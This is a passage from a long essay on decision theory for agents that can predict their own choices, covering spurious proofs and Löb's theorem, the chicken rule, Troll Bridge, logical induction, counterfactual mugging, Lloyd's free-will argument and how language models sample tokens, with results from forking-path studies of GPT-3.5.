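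Both papers use the theorem to show how programs can cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, and both cooperate. Self-fulfilling proofs are therefore not always harmful, since this program looks for a proof that triggers the better outcome, unlike the program with the two bills, which looks for one that triggers the worse.

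Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 5 the response to a proof and 10 the default. A fairer program would look for any proof of what the two bills yield and take the better one. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the 10, because the universe's code is so simple that the correct proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer, while the spurious one does not, because it bypasses the complicated code. The program then finds the spurious proof first.

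Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly how the order matters for another type of program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which the program is meant to model.) For each bill, the program goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the 10 if there is a tie. Benson-Tilsen gives it an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof, so it never misses one. His theorem gives these results for the two bills:

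| First payoff checked for 5 | First payoff checked for 10 | Bill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, a proof that the program won't take 10 would also give it a proof that taking 10 yields 0. The program would record that payoff first and take 5, which would make the original proof correct. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. In the second row, a similar argument rules out taking 5, so the order of the lists determines the choice. Benson-Tilsen proves that an order guarantees the best action, whatever the real payoffs are, if and only if every list starts with the best possible payoff or with a dummy value higher than any payoff.

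### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov had already found a more direct way to protect such a program. Before looking at payoffs, the program checks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. People call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose a sound system contained a proof that the program will not take 10. The program would find the proof and take 10, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and for the same reason it contains no proof that the program will not take 5. This means the program never uses its rule of taking an option when it finds a proof that it will not take it.

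This also removes the spurious proof. The system can prove from the universe's code that taking 10 yields 10. If it could also prove that taking 10 yields 0, it could combine the two results to prove that the program does not take 10. Since it cannot prove that, the only payoff it can prove for taking 10 is 10, and the program takes the 10.

In Askell's terms, the program rebels against its own proofs, so Prediction has to be given up. The program also meets, in a logical form, Levi's requirement that a deliberator must not have ruled out any of her options. On the ignorance accounts, this ignorance had no clear purpose beyond making deliberation possible. Here it prevents the program from drawing worthless conclusions about the bill it will not take.

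The program is deterministic, however, so its choice is settled in fact. An observer who assumes that the system is sound can follow the argument above and prove that the program takes 10. The program cannot prove that its own system is sound, so it cannot do the same, and both options stay open in its reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the program seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The argument also needs the imaginary device that detects every proof, whereas a real program can only make sure there is no proof short enough for it to find.

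People don't seem to need such a rule. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person can know she will take the $10 and still consider taking the $5. She might even think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this absurd thought is harmless because $5 still looks worse than $10. This supports Hájek's view that someone can be certain what she will choose and still compare her options. She can separate what an option would yield from what her taking it would reveal about her, which the program with the two bills cannot do.

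### Exploring at random

An agent can still have this problem if it is slightly uncertain what it will do, as any program should be given that real machines can fail. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent 95 per cent sure that it faces the choice between 5 and 10 can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. An agent that thinks only a malfunction could make it choose differently may also mistake the malfunction's bad effects for effects of the alternative.

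*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an exchange in which Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers questions about decision theory. In one example, an agent can take $1 or $100. It believes that it will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray hits its brain and reverses its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. An evidential decision theorist reasons that taking the $100 would leave it $900 worse off, so it takes the $1, which is consistent with its belief. A causal decision theorist reasons that taking the money does not cause cosmic rays, so it takes the $100, and its belief turns out to be false.

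Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the $100 and find that no hospital visit follows. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as exceptions and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of small changes. Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't. The condition can be changed to giving the action a probability of zero, and then to giving it a probability below epsilon. The last change is to take the action at random with probability epsilon, which is exploration. The chicken rule keeps every option consistent with what the agent can prove, and exploration provides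 experience of every option. But an exploring agent actually takes bad options, whereas the chicken rule works through a threat that the agent never carries out. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroyed the world.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken for the agent's usual reasons. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or regards it as a freak event. But an agent that learned from this that stealing is profitable, and made it a policy, would not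 get the job.

### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means that the agent crosses although its proof system is inconsistent. (An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea.)

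The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the higher payoff. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose there is a proof of T, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing, such as 10.
3. The system has then proved that crossing yields both −10 and 10, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and the system can prove that too, so the system is inconsistent.
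4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if there is a proof of T, T is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove T.

The agent concludes that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it wades instead. This decision is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own system is consistent. But it is harder to defend the agent's certainty about the explosion, since arithmetic is almost certainly consistent and crossing a bridge would not change that.

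An agent that weighs probabilities makes the same mistake. In this version, the agent follows a chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion, however small the damage. If the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit and the agent had started out 99 per cent sure that the bridge was safe, crossing should have been worth about 9.9 units to it, yet it would still wade. Demski adds that an agent that learned from experience might cross safely many times, find the proof one day, and never cross again.

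One reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. Demski answered by comparing the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is mad. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be mad to play it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she might avoid a good move only because she expects to avoid it.

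Demski's answer is convincing for chess, where nothing on the board depends on why a player moves. The troll does respond to the agent's reasons, so some thought about them is relevant. But the agent should weigh the risk that its reasoning is faulty, whereas the proof makes it treat the fault as certain. An agent that learned only from rewards, without proving anything, could cross if it started out confident enough. In the probabilistic version, the agent's initial confidence makes no difference.

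The mathematical original, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, replied to Scott Garrabrant, who had suggested, roughly, that the real consequences of an action are those with much shorter proofs than the proof that the agent won't take it. The counterexample shows that a short proof can be misleading too. Demski concludes that agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, although the rule exposes them to trolls. He thinks avoiding both problems might require a full account of what would follow from each action.

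### What would follow from an impossible choice

A counterfactual about one's own action says what would follow if one took an option, including one that one will not take. If a program's code fixes that it takes 5, then logic rules out its taking 10, and a counterfactual about taking 10 has an impossible condition. On the standard account, all counterfactuals with impossible conditions are true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which could not have been fish. The standard account makes it true that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and also true that it would be exactly the same. An agent cannot use such counterfactuals to choose between options, because every claim about the rejected option's payoff would be true.

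Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the problem can also make an option look too good. Suppose a proof-searching procedure evaluates a program that always outputs "Low", when "High", "Medium" and "Low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if the program did output "Medium", it would get 3. So the procedure may recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, the difficulty Nesov had with planets.

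Causal models avoid these vacuous truths. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains the usual method, which is to delete the equation that determines the action, set the action to the value being considered, and recalculate whatever depends on it. If we set the program's choice to 10, the universe returns 10, and if we set it to 5, the universe returns 5. These results don't depend on what the program predicts it will do.

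But someone has to decide which part of the world is the action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this is easy for the two bills because we invented the problem and left a gap in it for the agent. A physical agent inside the world it reasons about has to find that gap itself, and there may be more than one. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose one program compares its options by changing only its own action, holding the other's probability of cooperating fixed at p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. If it instead changes the output of the algorithm that both programs run, they either both cooperate or both defect, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

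*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops the usual assumption that one agent's policy can change while everything else stays the same. The agents' counterfactuals instead include possible functional relations between the agents and their environment. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This is progress on problems involving copies, but the results depend on which relations the agents consider possible and how likely they consider each one.

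Demski compares two approaches in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. On the inferential approach, an agent adds "I take this action" to what it knows and works out what follows, as with any new information. This leads to the Troll Bridge problem. On the subjective approach, an agent's counterfactual beliefs need to meet only a few coherence conditions, much as probabilities do. The agent could then still expect to cross safely after proving that the bridge would explode if it crossed. However, Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional expectations, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money.

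Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in practice without being the same by definition. They could then differ under the supposition that there is a proof of T. The agent might cross in that case even though its system was consistent, so step 2 would fail, and so would the proof that relies on it. The suggestion is ingenious, but Demski says he has not constructed a theory that does this.

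### Making the rejected options inconsistent

Soares thinks the impossibility of the rejected options is not a defect. In the MIRI exchange, he argues that any deterministic algorithm that reasons about what to do has to imagine impossible things, because it considers several actions and will take only one. He also claims that all decision-making power comes from the ability to create contradictions. A chess program that ranks capturing above castling cannot castle without contradicting its own code, and the programmer intended this.

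His most detailed example concerns a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor knows whether it does. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

- she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter; or
- she has termites and will not pay when she gets the letter.

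If she is someone who pays, she gets the letter only when she has no termites, whereas someone who refuses gets it only when she has them. Her policy therefore determines when she gets the letter, but does not affect whether she has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 10 per cent. Refusing then costs her $100,000 on average, while paying costs $100,900, because she also loses $1,000 in the 90 per cent of cases without termites. Soares concludes that she should refuse even after getting the letter. An evidential decision theorist would pay, because paying is good evidence that she has no termites.

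The homeowner cannot actually receive the letter in a house without termites and refuse to pay. Soares thinks she is right to consider this case anyway, because the predictor has to consider it too, and her refusal prevents him from sending the letter when there are no termites. This requires her reasoning to help determine which situations are consistent, much as the laptop's move depends on its search, but it doesn't require her choice to be metaphysically open.

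This is a good explanation of why an agent should consider options that it is about to make impossible, but it is less help in deciding which ones to make impossible. The program that takes the five-dollar bill also makes its other, better option inconsistent. Soares accepts that the difficulty is to say which impossibilities an agent should imagine. He favours functional decision theory, in which the agent imagines its algorithm giving a different output wherever that algorithm runs. But he and Fallenstein had already conceded that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

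## A digit of pi that nobody has computed

The program with the two bills went wrong because it could prove too much about its own action. Most reasoners have the opposite problem and have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. For example, arithmetic fixes whether the 10^100th digit of pi is odd or even, but no computer has come close to computing it. The digit is settled more firmly than determinism would settle a choice, since a different past or different laws of nature would not have changed it. Yet it is sensible to accept a bet that wins $3 if the digit is odd and loses $2 if it is even, as it would be with a coin toss.

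*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure what it will output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the result, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. We have to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but we can find the digit just by thinking. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, meaning that logic or arithmetic already fixes the answer but the reasoner has not worked it out. The chess program had this kind of uncertainty when it gave each possible result of a deeper search a probability of one half.

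### Why probability theory rules it out

Someone who gives "the digit is odd" a probability of one half breaks a basic law of probability. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is odd. That fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is odd. By the same reasoning, if the digit is even, she must be certain that it is even. She can't give a probability of one half in either case. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

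The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who breaks them. Suppose the digit is odd, and for 50 cents she sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if it is odd. If he has done the calculation, he is certain to gain 50 cents. But Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that she doesn't. Losing to someone who has done more arithmetic is little evidence of irrationality.

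The laws also leave little room for deliberation. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a program that obeyed them and knew its own code should already know what it would do. The laws describe a reasoner who has finished every calculation, but the hiker adding up distances on his map is still doing one.

### Prices for unproved statements

Logical induction replaces these laws with the weaker requirement that nobody can take unlimited money from the reasoner *by an efficient method*. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. Meanwhile, a slow process produces theorems. By day *n*, for instance, it might have produced every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

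Imaginary traders look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose a share in "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents and a share in "the digit is even" costs 40. A trader who buys both spends 90 cents and is sure to receive $1. The only thing he needs to know about pi is that each digit is either odd or even. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake, the trader can keep profiting from it, so the prices have to change.

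The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades on day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that is a logical inductor. It simulates more traders each day, keeps each one within a budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing.

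Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Like Bob, who defied every forecast, it makes any price look wrong. If a trader bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold whenever it was 50 or above, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so that a trader who switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. With one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents, eventually coming so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether they are above or below it.

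### What a logical inductor gets right

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties that people had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty from this one condition. The probabilities become consistent with each other and with the theorems as time goes to infinity. Before that, the reasoner learns patterns faster than it could prove the individual cases. Given an easily generated list of programs that all eventually stop, it comes to expect each one to stop, even if some would take far too long to run. If the far digits of pi have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent before it knows the answer.

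A logical inductor also learns what its own probabilities are, and it mostly trusts its later ones. The No Expected Net Update result shows that the probability it gives a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that statement later. If it could tell that tomorrow's calculations would raise the probability, it would raise the probability now. This is a version of the Reflection principle for a reasoner who learns by thinking.

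These results don't guarantee a sensible answer about any particular digit on any particular day. They concern long sequences of statements, and there is no useful limit on how long the reasoner takes to become reliable. One could replace its probabilities for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and there is no way to focus its computation on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

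Garrabrant and colleagues also have no guarantee about counterfactuals with impossible conditions. In 1993, before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor may have reasonable opinions about such a case before a proof is found, but nobody has shown that it must. An agent could therefore be unsure whether it will take the five dollars or the ten and still have absurd expectations about what would happen if it took one of them.

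### Forecasting one's own later estimates

People who want to do good often worry that their actions have many consequences they have never thought of. DiGiovanni, who writes about this problem of "unawareness", argues that new considerations have reversed people's conclusions so often that undiscovered ones may well reverse them again. He concludes that the expected values of their actions are too imprecise to justify a choice. A recent forum post replies that unawareness is better understood as a shortage of computation.

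Suppose a campaigner against beef knows that people who give it up partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Then someone points out that her campaign may increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. This already followed from facts she knew, so under ordinary probability theory it should not change her mind, but clearly it can.

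The post then tries to measure how likely such a reversal is. Let v be her current estimate of how much better one action is than another. The main premise is that she cannot predict whether further thought will raise or lower this estimate, so v is also the average of the estimates she might eventually reach. Let R be the average squared distance between v and her eventual estimate. A standard inequality then limits the probability that she will end up preferring the other action:

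P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v is 3, the probability is at most 10 per cent when R is 1 and at most about 31 per cent when R is 4. She can stop thinking once this upper limit is low enough. The chess engine Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its preferred move has recently changed.

The premise about direction is reasonable as an ideal, for the same reason that No Expected Net Update is, but people often fail to satisfy it. Someone planning to renovate a house may know that her cost estimates nearly always rise and still start with one that is too low. Even a logical inductor satisfies the premise only approximately and in the long run.

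R is even harder for her to know. The post estimates it from how much her view has changed so far, assuming that people usually think of the most important considerations first. But it also says that people can only judge importance by their own picture of the world, which may be mistaken. The method is therefore least reliable for someone whose picture leaves out something large, which is the case that worried DiGiovanni. Unlike a chess program, which has a complete list of legal moves, the campaigner has no complete list of consequences. Still, the argument gives her a reason not to suspend judgement just because she might think of something else.

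### Paying $100 for an odd digit

Always acting on the latest estimate can be a mistake, even if later estimates tend to be better. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Before she sees the card, she would therefore want to commit to hiding it, even if it turns out to be low.

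Under updateless decision theory, she should do whatever she would have committed herself to. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, has the same structure. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks a player for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the money.

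Now replace the coin with the millionth digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it were even, provided he predicted that the player would pay if it were odd. Before she knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth:

(0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950

Once she has worked out that the digit is odd, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing.

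*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by imagining an agent that must write a program to face the predictor in its place. The agent cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The agent only has to decide whether the program should pay when the predictor asks, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An agent that would take the bet should write a program that pays, even though the answer may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* adds that such a program need not ignore arithmetic in general. If someone offered it a straightforward bet on the digit, it should do the calculation and use the result.

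The case against paying is that calculating the digit differs from seeing how a coin landed. When the player sees tails, she learns which of two possible situations she is in, and $4,950 is still the right average over both. But calculating the digit shows her that one of the situations was never possible. On this view, the policy was always worth −$100, and the higher figure only reflected her ignorance. One contributor to the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes on roughly these grounds that she shouldn't pay.

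But the same could be true of the coin. If determinism is true, the past had already fixed that it would land tails. Another contributor imagines a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer. So if a player would pay after a determined coin toss, the impossibility of the other outcome is not a good enough reason for them to refuse in the case of pi.

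One possible reason is that the predictor may have cheated. If he knew the digits beforehand, he could have picked an odd one, and then the player's 50-50 odds were too generous. He could make the game fair by tossing a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit leads to a request for money, but then the randomness would come from the coin instead of the digit.

It is also unclear how the predictor, when the digit is even, could work out what the player would do if it were odd. Suppose he runs a copy of her program and tells it, falsely, that the digit is odd. A program that checks his claim could pay when the claim is false and refuse when it is true. It would collect $10,000 if the digit were even and lose nothing if it were odd, for an average of $5,000. To prevent this, he could change the result of the check to "odd" and see what the program does next. This works if the program finds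 the digit in one identifiable step, but not if information about the digit is spread throughout its code.

Another suggestion is that he should assume whichever response has the shorter proof. An obvious objection is that the digit itself might have a very short proof, which would give no information about what the player would have done. The suggestion also resembles Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length, and the mathematical version of the troll problem was a counterexample to that conjecture.

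### How early the earlier standpoint should be

Everyone was once unsure of things that now seem obvious. Suppose someone asks a thirty-year-old woman for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. She might seem obliged to pay, since at three she did not know that it does. But at three she also could not have worked out that the bet was worth taking. A standpoint must include enough arithmetic to evaluate the offer but not enough to find the digit, and the theory does not specify where between these limits it should be.

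*Notes on logical priors* suggests that a program should decide from the standpoint of its creators, who could not calculate certain things. This gives a definite answer but makes the right action depend on how fast the programmers' computers were. With a faster machine, they would have known that the digit was odd and written a program that refuses. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more general difficulty that updateless decision theory assumes an agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities. They regard combining the theory with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

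The argument for paying is strongest when someone actually wrote the program, or made a commitment, before she knew the digit. Her ignorance at that time is then part of how the agent came to exist. If nothing like this happened, it is hard to see why one stage of her past ignorance should bind her more than another.

### Lloyd's contrary program

In the logical-coin problem, the player is uncertain about a calculation outside herself. Seth Lloyd applies the same idea to an agent's own decisions in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He argues that people feel free because they cannot know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding. This would be true even if the process were deterministic, and adding quantum randomness would not make the process any freer.

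Lloyd adapts Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no to a question, and he counts a program that has not answered within a set time as answering no.

1. Give every such program a number. Suppose some method can predict, within the time limit, how any program will answer any question.
2. Build a contrary program. Given a number *k*, it uses the method to predict what program *k* would answer if given its own number, and then gives the opposite answer.
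3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary program also finishes within the limit.
4. Give the contrary program its own number. It predicts its own answer and gives the opposite, so the method was wrong.

Any general method for predicting what deciders do must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. A slower method can succeed, in a time that grows roughly with the square of the deciders' time limit, whereas no method can solve the original halting problem, however long it takes.

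Lloyd infers that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself, and that this is why the future feels undecided to a person making a choice. But the proof shows only that a general method must sometimes be slower, not that any ordinary human decision is one of the hard cases, and the contrary program is hardly typical. Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along that he would.

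The proof is also about the number of computational steps, not the time they take. It therefore doesn't rule out a case Lloyd imagines, in which a computer simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works and announces her decision before she reaches it. He can still say that she doesn't know the answer while she is deciding, even if someone else does. But then her ignorance explains her sense of freedom, and the theorem explains only why some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable.

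### What the digits of pi leave out

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its result than to go through its steps or do equivalent work. A program that calculates digits of pi may be irreducible, although nobody has proved it. Shortcuts can also turn up unexpectedly. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula for calculating a binary digit of pi without first calculating the ones before it.

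Suppose no further shortcut exists. The program's next digit is then fixed but unknown, and nobody can find it without running the computation. Yet the program chooses nothing, because it has no options and no value we could change to make it reject a 7 in favour of a 4. An uncomputed result is therefore not enough for agency. Lloyd's lunch suggests that it isn't necessary either, because his order was easy to predict and he still chose it.

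In Lloyd's test, an agent should believe it has free will if it makes decisions, reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, can model itself and others at least partly, and cannot predict its own decisions, so unpredictability alone is not enough. A thermostat and an ordinary pi program both fail because they cannot model themselves, although a pi program that answers "Is this digit odd?" would count as one of his deciders. If someone added a module that modelled the program and correctly reported that it could not predict its next digit, the program would seem to pass the whole test, but it still wouldn't be choosing its digits.

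*Free agency and determinism* (2021), which discusses Lloyd's argument, tries to define "computational sourcehood". Roughly, an agent would be the source of its actions if anyone who predicted them successfully had to reproduce the relevant parts of the agent's own process, however long the prediction took. This definition is closer to what people mean when they say that a choice was theirs. It is also less vulnerable to the example of pi, since very different programs can produce the same digits. But Lloyd's wife could predict his order by remembering his previous ones, without reproducing his deliberation.

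A better defence specifies what kind of calculation is unfinished. Lloyd was comparing dishes, and he would have ordered whichever one he came to prefer. Computational irreducibility might explain why he sometimes cannot skip the comparison, but the order is his choice because he made the comparison. His wife's forecast does not change this. If the waiter had told him the kitchen was out of green chile, he would have gone back to the menu, and she might have had to guess.

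## A language model partway through an answer

Lloyd chose his lunch order even though it was easy to predict. By contrast, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, may give two different answers when someone asks it the same question twice, and it is unclear whether it chose either of them.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a neural network takes the existing text as input and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A much simpler procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text. Both steps repeat with the longer text until the answer is complete.

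Suppose someone asks a model which wine to drink with dinner. It has written "I would order", and the network gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "white" 0.4. (A real network spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens.) If the program that chooses the next token draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, about six answers in ten will recommend red. If it always picks the more likely token (greedy decoding), every answer will recommend red. The network calculates the same probabilities in either case.

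A setting called temperature covers the cases in between. At temperature T, the chance of red is:

P(red) = 0.6^(1/T) / [0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T)]

This is 0.6 when T is 1, about 0.69 when T is 0.5, and about 0.98 when T is 0.1. Whoever runs the model can therefore cut the chance of white from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent by lowering T, without altering the network. Drawing the next token at random doesn't make it metaphysically open either, since the "random" numbers usually come from a fixed formula, as they did in Taylor and Dennett's chess computer.

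### What the 0.4 describes

The probability of the rejected token affects what the program writes. If the network had given "white" 0.7 and "red" 0.3, greedy decoding would have picked "white". So the program passes the test that separated a chess program from a thermostat.

But the figures in the two programs measure different things. The chess program's 0.55 for castling was an estimate of how the game would go if it castled. The 0.4 is closer to an act credence, since it is a probability that the program will take a certain step. It doesn't estimate how dinner would go with white wine, and the network can compute it without comparing the wines. Spohn thought act credences had no use in making a decision, but the procedure that picks the next token uses only these probabilities.

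It is an odd act credence, though, because its accuracy depends on the decoding settings. The probability of white is 0.4 if the token is drawn at random at a temperature of 1, but 0 under greedy decoding. The distribution therefore shows what the model can write next only in combination with a rule for picking tokens.

A model may still compare options over a longer stretch of text. Before recommending white wine, it could write that red would suit the lamb, that white would suit the fish, and that most of the guests are having fish. These sentences represent what would follow from each recommendation, much as the chess program's table did. Many models now write reasoning like this, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The written comparison may affect the answer, or it may only accompany an answer that was already settled.

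### Finishing the same answer many times

To see which conclusions are still open to a model partway through an answer, researchers can stop it there, let it finish many times, and count how often it reaches each conclusion. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They used 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had the model answer each question once. At every token in that answer, they tried up to ten possible tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5 per cent, and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers.

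They could then calculate how likely each final answer was at any point in the text:

P(final answer) = sum over possible next tokens of P(token) × P(final answer given that token)

Suppose the model then suggests a dish to go with the wine, and it suggests lamb 90 per cent of the time after "red" but 20 per cent after "white". Before the model picks a wine, the probability of lamb is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2), or 0.62. One token later, it is either 0.9 or 0.2. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if it makes a large difference to the outcome.

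One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. During the first part of the model's answer, the most likely conclusion was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model began to write "Mia Sara", an actress born on 19 June 1967, and the probability of it concluding with Robin Tunney fell sharply.

The model had written this answer by greedy decoding, which can miss the most likely conclusion because it compares individual tokens rather than whole answers. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the wrong answer, while two others have 0.3 each and both lead to the right one, greedy decoding will always give the wrong answer. Random sampling would give the right one 60 per cent of the time.

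Some forks came at stranger places. In a physics question, the model wrote a formula that gives the correct result, 8.9 metres per second squared, but then wrote 9.8. The first digit had a 54 per cent probability of being 9 and a 29 per cent probability of being 8, so the written reasoning had not settled the answer. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket and $504 if it wrote "by".

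Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to find abrupt changes in the outcome probabilities along each answer. They also estimated the chance of drawing a whole answer at random without picking a token that greatly changed those probabilities. With two possible outcomes, a change from 50–50 to about 92–8 would count.

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average chance of avoiding a fork |
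|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| Factual questions with several steps | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with a given ending | 7% | 0.27 |

The chances in the last column are low because small risks add up. If each of 100 tokens carried a 2 per cent risk of a fork, the chance of avoiding a fork at every one would be 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The two measures can also give different results, because the first follows the tokens the model wrote, while the second includes those it might have written. None of the coin-flip answers had an abrupt change, for example, but random drawing had only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a fork.

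In an example from Bigelow and colleagues, a storyteller who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" will correct herself, whereas a language model might go on to write a story about a hole. They suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while language models may decide as they go unless they can reason in hidden text first.

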